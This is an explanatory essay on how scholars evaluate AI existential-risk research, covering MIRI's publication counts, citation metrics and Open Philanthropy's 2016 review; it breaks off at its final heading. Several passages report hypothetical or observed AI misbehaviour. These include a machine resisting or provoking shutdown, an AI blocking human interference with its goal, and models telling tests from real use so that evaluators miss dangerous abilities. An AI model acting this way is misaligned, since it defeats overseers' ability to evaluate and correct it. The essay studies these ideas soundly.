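# How academic communities evaluate and receive research on existential risk from AI

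## What is being judged, and who judges it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI risk research discusses this possibility, argues for or against it, or proposes ways to reduce the danger. It began as scattered remarks by mathematicians and became a small field after 2000. Scholars inside and outside the field assess it by counting its publications, reading individual works, polling researchers, tracing citations and reviewing the literature.

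### The claim in its main forms

The best-known form is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would take but were improving at autonomous work. They also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators.

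Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, summarize the classic argument as follows. A leap in AI capabilities produces a general, goal-directed system able to dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal would make such a system dangerous, because extra resources and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal (known as instrumental convergence). Building it therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers take great care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration is a machine tasked with making paperclips, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

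Some of the sharpest objections came from people who take the risk seriously. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act on the values of some person or group), pointed out that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, which makes a sudden leap less likely. Eric Drexler expected many bounded AI services instead of one general agent. Ben Garfinkel challenged instrumental convergence with an analogy to aeroplanes. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet engineers reliably pick the arrangement with all of them shut. We can therefore infer little about the design people will choose from the fact that most possible designs share a bad property. Burden and colleagues, who write from inside the field, think the case survives, since a catastrophe does not require a sudden leap and the other premises remain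 plausible. They also call for far more work on the problem.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do great harm. Some of that harm has already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on an OECD database of incidents up to August 2026, rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and reports that incidents are rising fast. Fraud does not threaten the species, so the existential worry depends much more on weapons such as engineered pathogens. On these, the same publication cites an expert consensus that frontier models are lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

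*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society's main systems bit by bit through ordinary incentives, without a rogue AI, a villain, or any single breakthrough in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the rapid takeovers in older accounts and lists several versions from 2025. In 2019, before the idea had this name, Christiano sketched a world in which AI systems pursue slightly wrong targets, such as lower reported crime, and humans lose most of their control with no identifiable moment when it happens.

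### Three questions that assessments mix

An assessor can ask whether AI poses an existential risk, whether a given piece of work is competent, and whether peers accept it. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

In a 2015 paper on off switches, summarised by Burden and colleagues, Nate Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much it values an outcome. If shutdown has too low a utility, the machine will resist the button. If the utility is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing it. If the designers make it indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. A careful reader can judge whether the work is competent by checking that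 these conclusions follow from the model. That check can't settle whether the danger is real, which depends on whether advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser at all. Burden and colleagues note that humans mostly do not. The paper's acceptance by a workshop attached to a large AI conference shows only that a few reviewers thought it worth discussing.

The same distinctions apply to larger bodies of evidence. A thin publication record may be evidence against an institute's competence, or may reflect where it chose to publish, but it doesn't change the size of the risk. A survey in which many researchers worry about catastrophe measures how widely they accept a conclusion, not the quality of any particular paper. The questions are still related, because rejection by competent specialists is a reason to doubt an argument, and a stronger one if they read it closely.

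### From Turing's remark to government institutes

In 1950 Alan Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence, but he defended conjecture as useful so long as authors keep it separate from proved fact. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, in a passage that Wang (2024) quotes in *Contesting AI Safety*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge added the possibility of human extinction.

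In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees, an early critic from outside the field, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees was not hostile to the wider study of existential risk, and later helped to found a centre for it at Cambridge.

Small institutes came next. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their writers borrowed tools from decision theory and treated future AI as an ideally rational agent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered this work for a wide audience. It appeared two years into the rapid rise of neural networks, which gave researchers working systems on which to test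 ideas about safety. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI also hired alignment researchers and offered them computing power that universities could not match.

AI safety was slow to gain academic respect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares the feeling to suspicion of a religious recruiter, but also reports that safety is now a hot topic among students. The field has had financial help from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, which has put more than $205 million into AI-related groups since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also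 Transformer's main funder. Governments became involved from 2023, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit, and both Britain and the United States set up institutes to study and test advanced models.

### The judges and their standards

Machine learning researchers mostly want experiments with a method, a fair comparison and a result that others can reproduce. That standard is hard to apply to claims about machines nobody has built. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that exist. A reviewer can check an experiment on today's model, but applying its findings to a more capable successor requires assuming that the two are alike in the relevant way.

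Philosophers look for valid arguments, clear definitions and honest treatment of objections. The paperclip machine is a respectable thought experiment by this standard, but a machine learning reviewer would find no result in it. Philosophers have also taken up technical topics. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review what philosophers could contribute to topics such as the supervision of systems more capable than their designers.

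Specialists in risk usually combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity and ask whether the resulting risk is acceptable. They can use accident records to assess car brakes, but for extinction they must rely on models, analogies and expert judgement. Economists want a model with explicit incentives, and data where data exist. Their methods suit gradual disempowerment better than sudden takeover because they already measure wages and employment, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they disagree even on whether new jobs will make up for those that AI destroys.

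Researchers in science and technology studies use fieldwork, interviews and documents to study how research communities come to know things. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) treat AI safety as one community with shared values and methods, and examine its web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Such a study can show why a belief spread but not, by itself, whether the belief is true. Researchers in AI ethics, whose relations with the AI safety community are often tense, give most weight to documented harm to identifiable people, such as discrimination or surveillance.

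### Where the work appears, and who checks it

At a journal, an editor reads the manuscript and may reject it immediately (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise, the editor sends it to a few specialists, usually anonymous to the author, who report on its errors, originality and importance. The author revises the manuscript, and the editor decides whether to publish it. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so acceptance means a few informed people read the work and found it sound. The organisers of the new Alignment Journal complain that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and that their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature.

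In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals. They review papers in batches against a fixed deadline and can recruit submitting authors as reviewers, which makes them faster than journals but leaves the reviewers rushed. AI ethics has had two conferences of its own since 2018, FAccT and AIES, but AI safety has had none. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) recorded only workshops and panels on safety at the large conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to the subject. Workshops screen papers lightly, and the papers they accept often do not count as formal publications.

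Books vary. A university press normally asks academic referees for their opinion, while a commercial publisher may ask nobody outside the house.

Machine learning research of all kinds now usually appears first as a preprint. On arXiv, the main server, moderators check that a paper is suitable and correctly classified but do not referee it. In October 2025, however, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Much AI risk research takes these forms, so some of it has lost its easiest outlet.

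Institutes and companies decide what checking their own reports get. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it shows that "reviewed" can mean checked for how a report looks rather than for mistakes.

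On forums, researchers publish first and receive criticism afterwards. Anyone can read LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post. The more selective AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as the successor to a site from about 2015, and its founders thought a forum could provide faster and fuller peer review than a journal. This can be true of popular posts, which a dozen knowledgeable readers may criticise in detail within days. But the Alignment Journal's organisers say that less popular work often gets no deep expert review. A later assessor can seldom tell from the page whether a post received such review.

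To combine these virtues, the organisers plan to pay reviewers and have a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. One draft pay scale offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with a further $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for the summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered one week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026, with open submissions planned for October. The editors will turn away benchmark papers and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and are unlikely to review work on governance or social effects for now.

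### What counts as AI safety

Scholars disagree about what counts as AI safety research, which must be settled before the field can be judged. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three definitions. What they call the Safety Conception includes all and only projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on biased hiring software belongs as much as work on rogue superintelligence. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each is, which excludes Bostrom's philosophical arguments and most proposals for governing AI.

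They complain that researchers often profess the broad definition but act on the catastrophic one. Insiders partly agree. The LessWrong post *Alignment and safety part one* describes "AI Safety" as shorthand for existential safety, but grants that the term also covers more. A field's boundary affects who reviews a paper, who gets a grant and whom politicians consult. Chen (2023) reports in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole at the time of the British summit in November 2023.

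Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception explains why such different projects form one field, including research on making models robust or interpretable, which has no special tie to catastrophe. They also argue that adopting it should reduce harm, because funders and officials would weigh every project by its expected benefit and exclude no kind of harm in advance. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention by saying that work on those risks would keep its priority wherever its expected benefit justified it, though they suspect it often would not.

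The argument about explanation is the stronger of the two. The argument about harm compares a community that ranks projects purely by expected benefit with communities that work under an added restriction, so the setup almost guarantees that the unrestricted community does better. Real funders cannot observe expected benefit directly. Someone who thinks institutions habitually neglect unprecedented dangers could accept the comparison and still want a separate field to guard against that habit.

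Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older discipline of safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They treat both systemic injustice and speculative long-term existential risk as recent additions to this concept of safety, and take no position on whether the expansion is progress.

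The choice of definition changes what an assessor finds. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for AI papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations, and cut 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the field is far wider than existential risk. However, their search words favoured robustness research, and they acknowledge leaving out the forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk first appears. An assessor who held the Catastrophic Conception would exclude most of the 383 papers and search LessWrong.

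## Counting and classifying a publication record

Assessors often begin with the publication record of a person or an institute, which is a dated list of works with the venue of each and the kind of review it received. Every step in compiling the record involves a choice, and when the record is short, a single choice can double or halve the total.

### Building the list

The assessor first decides whose work to count and over what period. Besides its paid staff, an institute may have associates, visitors and advisers who hold jobs elsewhere, and people move between these groups. The assessor then gathers titles from the institute's website, the authors' own publication lists and scholarly databases, because each source is incomplete. Finally, the assessor records where each title appeared (a journal, conference proceedings, a workshop, an edited book or the institute's own site) and who reviewed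 it.

It is easy to make mistakes when counting and classifying publications. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a post by a philosopher of science on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the funder now called Coefficient Giving for a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI. The philosopher complained, among other things, that MIRI's website showed no journal articles since 2015. The post at first said the same of prestigious conference proceedings, but a correction acknowledged five conference papers from 2016, some of which looked like technical reports. The philosopher also objected that no journal had published "Logical Induction", the paper behind the grant, in the two years since it went online. In the comments, Gregory Lewis, who had drafted a bibliometric study of MIRI, pointed out that part of the paper had appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of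 TARK, a respectable conference. The philosopher had not seen this on MIRI's website and asked for a link.

A full version of the same paper is online and a partial one is in the proceedings, so counting both inflates the record. But an assessor who deletes the conference version as a duplicate is left with what looks like an unreviewed preprint. It is better to merge the versions into one entry, credit it with the strongest review any version received, and add a note if the reviewers saw only part of the work.

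Forthcoming works belong in a separate column, with the date of the count beside them. Authors use "forthcoming" for articles a journal has accepted, and sometimes for book chapters that are years from publication.

### The Singularity Institute's own count

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, counted its own peer-reviewed publications. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, reported as a "fun fact" that the institute's research fellows and research associates had eight peer-reviewed works due that year, compared with five published in all earlier years combined.

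The five works from 2000 to 2011 were three book chapters and two conference papers. Yudkowsky wrote all three chapters, one on levels of organisation in general intelligence and two for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The conference papers, by Yudkowsky and the associate Daniel Dewey, were both about the values of AI systems and appeared in the same proceedings.

A later update to the post shows that, of the eight works expected for 2012, all four journal articles came out that year and none of the four book chapters did. Three of the chapters were for one delayed book, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Four conference papers missing from the first list brought the total back to eight. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala wrote one of these, Dewey another, and the associate Bill Hibbard the other two.

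The forecast therefore gave the correct number, but half the titles were wrong. The update lists the four late chapters again as due in 2013, so anyone who copied the first list for 2012 and the later one for 2013 would count them twice.

The result changes again if only staff count:

| Works included | 2000–2011 | 2012, as first listed | 2012, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| By staff or associates | 5 | 8 | 8 |
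| By staff or associates, journal articles only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| By staff | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| By staff, leaving out Sotala | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first list and the final column each have four staff works, but only one of the four on the first list, an article by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, appeared in 2012. The other three in the final column are by Sotala, whom the institute hired late that year. Two of these are journal articles that were already on the first list, outside the staff column, and became staff publications because Sotala changed jobs. An assessor who wants to know what staff produced in 2012 while employed by the institute should count one paper, or two if Sotala had already joined when the conference paper appeared. Four is the number of works published during 2012 by the people on staff at the end of the year.

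The institute itself classified these works as peer-reviewed, and the reviewers were not always independent. Bostrom co-edited the book that contains two of the first five works, and he co-wrote two of the eight expected for 2012 with institute staff. An editor who shares an author's concerns can still insist on good work, but that editor's acceptance is weaker evidence of how the wider profession would judge the work.

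The institute's fellows and associates published 13 peer-reviewed works from 2000 to 2012: six conference papers, four journal articles and three chapters. That averages one a year, but eight of the 13 came out in 2012.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether 13 works is a poor record depends on how much similar people produce. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reproduces a long argument about this. In it, a critic with a physics doctorate who worked in machine learning and wrote as su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence. The critic called this "horribly unproductive", saying that most physics students publish as many papers on their own in about half the time.

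Those figures do not match the institute's count, which had reached 13 peer-reviewed works two years earlier. The critic gave no titles, so nobody can reconcile the two counts exactly. The most likely explanation is that the critic treated conference papers as unreviewed, which would be natural for a physicist but not for a computer scientist.

MIRI's defenders replied that the institute had spent most of its history on outreach and on strategic questions for which no journal existed, and had turned to mathematics only in 2013. Some added that chasing publications distorts research. The critic was not persuaded, having heard the institute's speakers describe technical research as its main purpose well before 2013. The critic had the better case on this point, because an organisation that raises money as a research institute should expect people to judge it on its research. But physics students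 are still not a fair comparison, because they join a field with agreed problems, experienced supervisors and many journals, and they often co-author papers with large teams.

The philosopher who questioned MIRI's grant thought a few papers in two or three years was a weak return, and held that AI groups with much smaller grants were far more productive. Lewis replied that Norwegian computer scientists, a closer comparison than physics students, published roughly half a paper to one paper per person per year, and that MIRI seemed to do about as well on peer-reviewed technical work. Alexander took the philosopher's standard to be a couple of solid papers a year from one good student. At these rates, a team of six would need three to six papers a year to match the Norwegians and about twelve to match the students. Lewis warned that his comparison was very broad and came from a draft already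 two years out of date. He would not have been surprised to find more productive groups, though he thought it less likely that they would be working on AI safety.

The philosopher named none of the more productive groups, so that claim is hard to test. The post compared MIRI's grant with a European Research Council starting grant, which is worth about €1.5 million, less than half as much. But a starting grant supports one early-career scientist and a small team for up to five years, while Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the MIRI grant as three years of general support for a whole institute. A fair comparison would divide both sums by people and years. It would also need an agreed count of papers. The philosopher found five MIRI papers for 2016 and none for 2017, while SciSpace, a search service for scholarly work, lists seven and five.

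Lewis had earlier been much harsher. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, which outside experts had read. Lewis then argued that nearly every outward sign of good research, including papers, academic endorsements and collaborations, was thin for an organisation with a turnover of $2 million a year. He had made much the same complaint more than four years before.

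Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, replied that MIRI had worked on its problems for over a decade and chose topics that looked unpromising to academia and industry. As a result, he said, outsiders needed a lot of background to see the point. He accepted that a cautious donor might reasonably wait for clearer results. Lewis thought it more likely that the research was not very good, and said that MIRI's explanation made the organization sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

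Lewis also bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. He lost, probably because of the 2017 grant, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. According to the philosopher, Open Philanthropy made that grant mainly because an anonymous reviewer thought highly of "Logical Induction". If so, one paper helped persuade Open Philanthropy when a longer list of publications had not, and a publication count would not have predicted the grant.

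### Output against budget

From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks published yearly comparisons of AI safety organisations for donors. Each year, Larks collected and judged the organisations' research and compared it with what each had spent. The 2021 comparison covered December 2020 to the end of November 2021, so that a review written in December would include twelve full months.

Nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Larks relied on judgement and a few stated rules. When authors came from several organisations, Larks usually gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation. Larks gave less credit for papers that researchers with no interest in safety would have written anyway. In 2016 Larks rated new theorems above introductory surveys, reasoning that theorems accumulate while a new survey tends to replace the last one.

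MIRI's results for 2016 show why judgement was unavoidable. Larks discussed eight MIRI papers from that year, when MIRI spent about $1.75 million. That works out to roughly $219,000 a paper, though Larks did not do this calculation. But "Logical Induction" had largely superseded two of the eight, and excluding those raises the cost to about $292,000. Larks also gave MIRI only part of the credit for another paper because its lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. These figures don't reflect that Larks found "Logical Induction" very impressive, or that Larks admitted not really following the mathematics of one of the superseded papers.

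The method favours established organisations, because a new one spends money before it publishes anything. It also covers large groups less completely. Russell's centre at Berkeley published so much in 2021 that Larks could review only a sample. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford had barred from fundraising, shared no financial information that year, so Larks could only guess that it spent a lot.

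By then Larks had also accumulated conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, and told readers to assume a conflict for every organisation reviewed. Such conflicts undermine an assessment based on judgement more than a count, because a sceptical reader can repeat the count. Larks has had no direct successor in advising donors. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey, refers to "the late Larks reviews" and says that directing donations is not its main aim.

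### Citations and the h-index

The critic in *Tumblr on MIRI* eventually based the case on citations, reasoning that if outreach was meant to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, the direct test was whether those researchers cited them. Praise from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk was at best a means to that end. The critic's most cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal publications combined, and many of MIRI's citations came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which MIRI cited in return.

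Alexander compared this with research on a psychiatric screening questionnaire, where three or four teams mostly cite one another because nobody else is interested. In a small field that produces 30 papers a year, even an excellent paper can get at most 30 citations a year from within the field. The low number of citations in 2014 did show that few AI researchers were using MIRI's work, but not whether the work was competent.

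The most common summary of a citation record is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h such that h of an author's works have at least h citations each. A researcher with six papers that have 30, 12, 6, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations but only three have at least five. A researcher whose only work is a book with 500 citations has an h-index of 1.

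The h-index rewards steady output over a few influential works. In SciSpace's list of MIRI authors, Yudkowsky has 759 citations from eight papers and an h-index of 7. Hibbard has fewer citations (634), but they are spread over 41 papers, and his h-index is 15. Luke Muehlhauser has 446 citations from four papers and an h-index of 3, which cannot exceed 4 unless he publishes more.

An h-index also depends on the length of a career, because it can rise even after its owner retires but can't fall unless the database changes. Hirsch suggested dividing it by the number of years since the researcher began publishing. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* quotes Hirsch's benchmarks: about 1 for a successful scientist, 2 for an outstanding one and 3 for a "truly unique" one. Over a 20-year career, those correspond to h-indexes of 20, 40 and 60. Hirsch had physicists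 in mind, and the benchmarks don't carry over to a field with far fewer papers.

Co-authorship raises the index because every author gets full credit. Shulman and Bostrom's article adds one work and all its citations to each of their records, while a fractional count would give each half. Researchers in fields where papers have many authors therefore get higher numbers for the same amount of work.

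The index also does not distinguish agreement from criticism. If ten philosophers each publish a refutation of Bostrom's argument, his citation count rises by ten. This is a particular problem for AI risk research, where the best-known works are also the most often criticised. To count approving citations, an assessor has to read the sentences in which they occur.

Databases add errors of their own. SciSpace has one entry for Benja Fallenstein, with nine papers and an h-index of 6, and another for Benya Fallenstein, with four papers and an h-index of 3. They are almost certainly the same person. The merged h-index could be anything from 6 to 9, depending on the citation counts of the individual papers.

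MacDonald gives Yudkowsky 1,021 citations and an h-index of 13, while SciSpace gives him 759 and 7. Neither source dates its figures, so some of the gap may be due to growth over time, and neither total should be treated as current. According to the ranges MacDonald cites, associate professors typically have an h-index of 6 to 10 and full professors 12 to 24. Yudkowsky's h-index is therefore in the full professor range by MacDonald's figure but the associate professor range by SciSpace's, so any h-index should be reported with its source and date.

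### What credentials show about a warning

MacDonald uses such figures to argue that Yudkowsky's views on extinction belong on the fringe, since more accomplished researchers disagree with them. The evidence comes from Metafact, a website where specialists answer questions. Ten AI specialists had answered a question there about whether AI was an existential threat to humanity. Eight said it was unlikely or extremely unlikely, one said likely, and one, Roman Yampolskiy, said near certain.

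MacDonald's ranking also counts Yudkowsky among the worried, although he did not take part. It lists nine sceptics instead of eight, and the extra one appears to be Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer with an h-index of 140. With both men included, the average h-index is about 41 for the sceptics and about 25 for the worried; without them, it is 28 and 30.5. Yampolskiy, the most alarmed of the ten, has an h-index of 44, higher than those of six of the eight sceptics. Ten volunteers are far too few for these averages to mean much, but the finding that the more accomplished researchers disagree with the warning depends on two people whom MacDonald seems to have added by hand.

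A more reasonable argument from a thin record is that someone who has rarely submitted work to specialists has passed fewer tests, so a busy reader is entitled to give that person's unexplained judgements less weight. How much this matters depends on how much of the warning the reader must take on trust. Readers can check an argument with explicit premises, such as the one about instrumental convergence, whoever wrote it. To accept a statement that everyone will almost certainly die, they have to trust the speaker's overall judgement, so a record of good judgement is relevant. Publications are still a poor measure of that judgement for someone who has mostly written outside academic venues.

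In discussing *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay in favour of deferring to experts, Lewis says that an outsider who bets against experts must believe both that expert communities go wrong fairly often and that the outsider can tell when. Lewis thinks that Yudkowsky's circle has failed this test on subjects such as theism and quantum mechanics, where specialists find its arguments crude. He still credits it with one big success, on AI, which is the subject at issue here. But recognising a neglected danger early is easier than estimating its probability.

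Others, conversely, cite the fame of researchers who warn about AI as evidence that it is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work behind modern neural networks, and both have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their warnings refute the common dismissal that only people ignorant of AI take the idea seriously. Scott Fahlman came close to that dismissal on Metafact when he said that all but two or three of the real AI experts he knew shared his view that AI did not threaten humanity's existence. But LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for related work, rejects their conclusion, so credentials cannot settle the dispute among them.

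A tally of endorsements can also count the same opinion twice. In an example from Lewis's essay, Adam gives a claim a probability of 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie independently settle on 0.4. The average of the three is about 0.53. But if Beatrice hears Adam's view first and moves to 0.6, and Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, he gets 0.6. His result is higher because Adam's opinion counts twice, directly and through Beatrice. If researchers become more worried because Hinton is worried, adding their names to his overstates the evidence in the same way.

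Building AI and predicting its effects are also different skills. Builders know which methods work, how training goes wrong and how far designers can control the result, and several premises in the argument that AI is dangerous depend on these facts. But the overall forecast also depends on competition between companies and on what governments do, and builders have no special training in either. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and soon learning which ones failed, and nobody has had that kind of practice in predicting human extinction.

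AI builders' forecasts have often been wrong, even on technical matters. Fahlman, whose work has more than 12,000 citations, said on Metafact that deep learning had brought progress in recognising patterns but not in planning or using general knowledge. He thought nothing likely to appear in the next couple of decades could make an AI takeover possible. Alan Bundy, with an h-index of 45, observed that a program such as AlphaGo could only play Go, and he did not expect general systems any time soon. Within a few years, single language models were writing software, answering questions in most academic subjects and carrying out long series of steps without help. Both men may still be right that AI will not destroy humanity, but this progress has weakened the technical reasons they gave.

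Hinton made the opposite error in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. He was right that software would become good at reading scans, but he misjudged the profession's future, which depended on much besides the software.

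## Having experts read the work

A funder who needs to know whether a particular piece of research is good can commission specialists to read it, since publication counts and reputations are not enough to tell. The funder can also ask them broader questions than a journal would, such as how many people could have obtained the same result and whether anyone needs it.

The best-documented example in AI risk research is Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI before awarding it a $500,000 grant in 2016. MIRI's researchers were then working mainly on Agent Foundations, a programme to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. They thought that without such a description, designers would not understand advanced AI well enough to make it safe. Hardly anyone else worked on these problems, so few people were clearly qualified to judge the results.

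### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional employee might contribute. It was also wary of older papers, because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated on them. Three of the five were finished papers and one was a draft. The fifth was a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had not yet written up and that it presented in person.

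Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written works so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two outsiders reviewed each written work except a paper on theorem proving, which got only one because so few people had the right background. No outsider reviewed the logical induction result, since MIRI had asked for confidentiality, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard the presentation and wrote reviews. That makes 17 reviews, with only seven from outsiders even though eight were recruited. Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, without names.

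Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked repeatedly with MIRI's staff. He had once been a MIRI research associate, and Christiano had worked with MIRI too, so any bias they had probably favoured it. Finally, the advisers and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

The review was meant to assess whether the agenda was relevant to the danger from AI and how much progress MIRI had made on it. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained which questions the outsiders and the advisers would each answer. The outsiders were to assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for the theory of reasoning with limited computing power, and did not need an opinion on AI risk. The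 advisers were to say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, setting aside its merits, and then to what extent further work of this kind would help to reduce the danger.

### What the reviewers thought

The theorem-proving paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, got very different answers to the two questions. The paper is about a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for its successor, so the program has to reason about proofs made by systems much like itself. Kurt Gödel's theorems seem to forbid this, because a consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem by having each version rely on slightly stronger assumptions than the next, which allows a chain of versions of any finite length.

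In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called this work an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work so far, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because future AI would probably reason by rules of thumb and only occasionally by proof. Another thought it about as promising as other safety research.

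"Inductive Coherence", a second paper, was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer used as an example a digit of π so far along that nobody can compute it. In ordinary probability theory, the claim that this digit is 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π, but a sensible person would say one in ten. The paper defined some conditions that such probabilities should meet and gave an algorithm whose probabilities eventually meet them.

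The outsiders objected mainly that the guarantees hold only "eventually". One noted that the running time is doubly exponential. If the number of steps were 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, it would be about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. The same reviewer suspected that a user who stopped early could not tell how close the estimate was to its final value. An adviser added that a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of things it had not proved, provided it would correct itself with more time. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideal theories of induction cannot be computed at all, so even a doubly exponential algorithm is progress.

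The third paper was about learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive after ever longer delays. Its two outside reviewers, both apparently specialists, disagreed about basic facts. One thought a junior professor or postdoc could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, but would need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it "in a day or two". One listed nine earlier papers and theses on delayed feedback and said that two of them already allowed unlimited delays, while the other knew of no earlier work that did. Only one identified specific errors in the proof of the main theorem. Both thought the result was of little importance, which was what the funder most needed to know, but if the funder had hired only one reviewer, its view of the paper's novelty and soundness would have depended on which one it hired.

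Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications to fill the gaps. He agreed with nearly all of the harsher review. He rejected one reviewer's suggestion that a simpler standard algorithm might work, because the paper included an example designed to make that algorithm fail.

### The verdict and the grant

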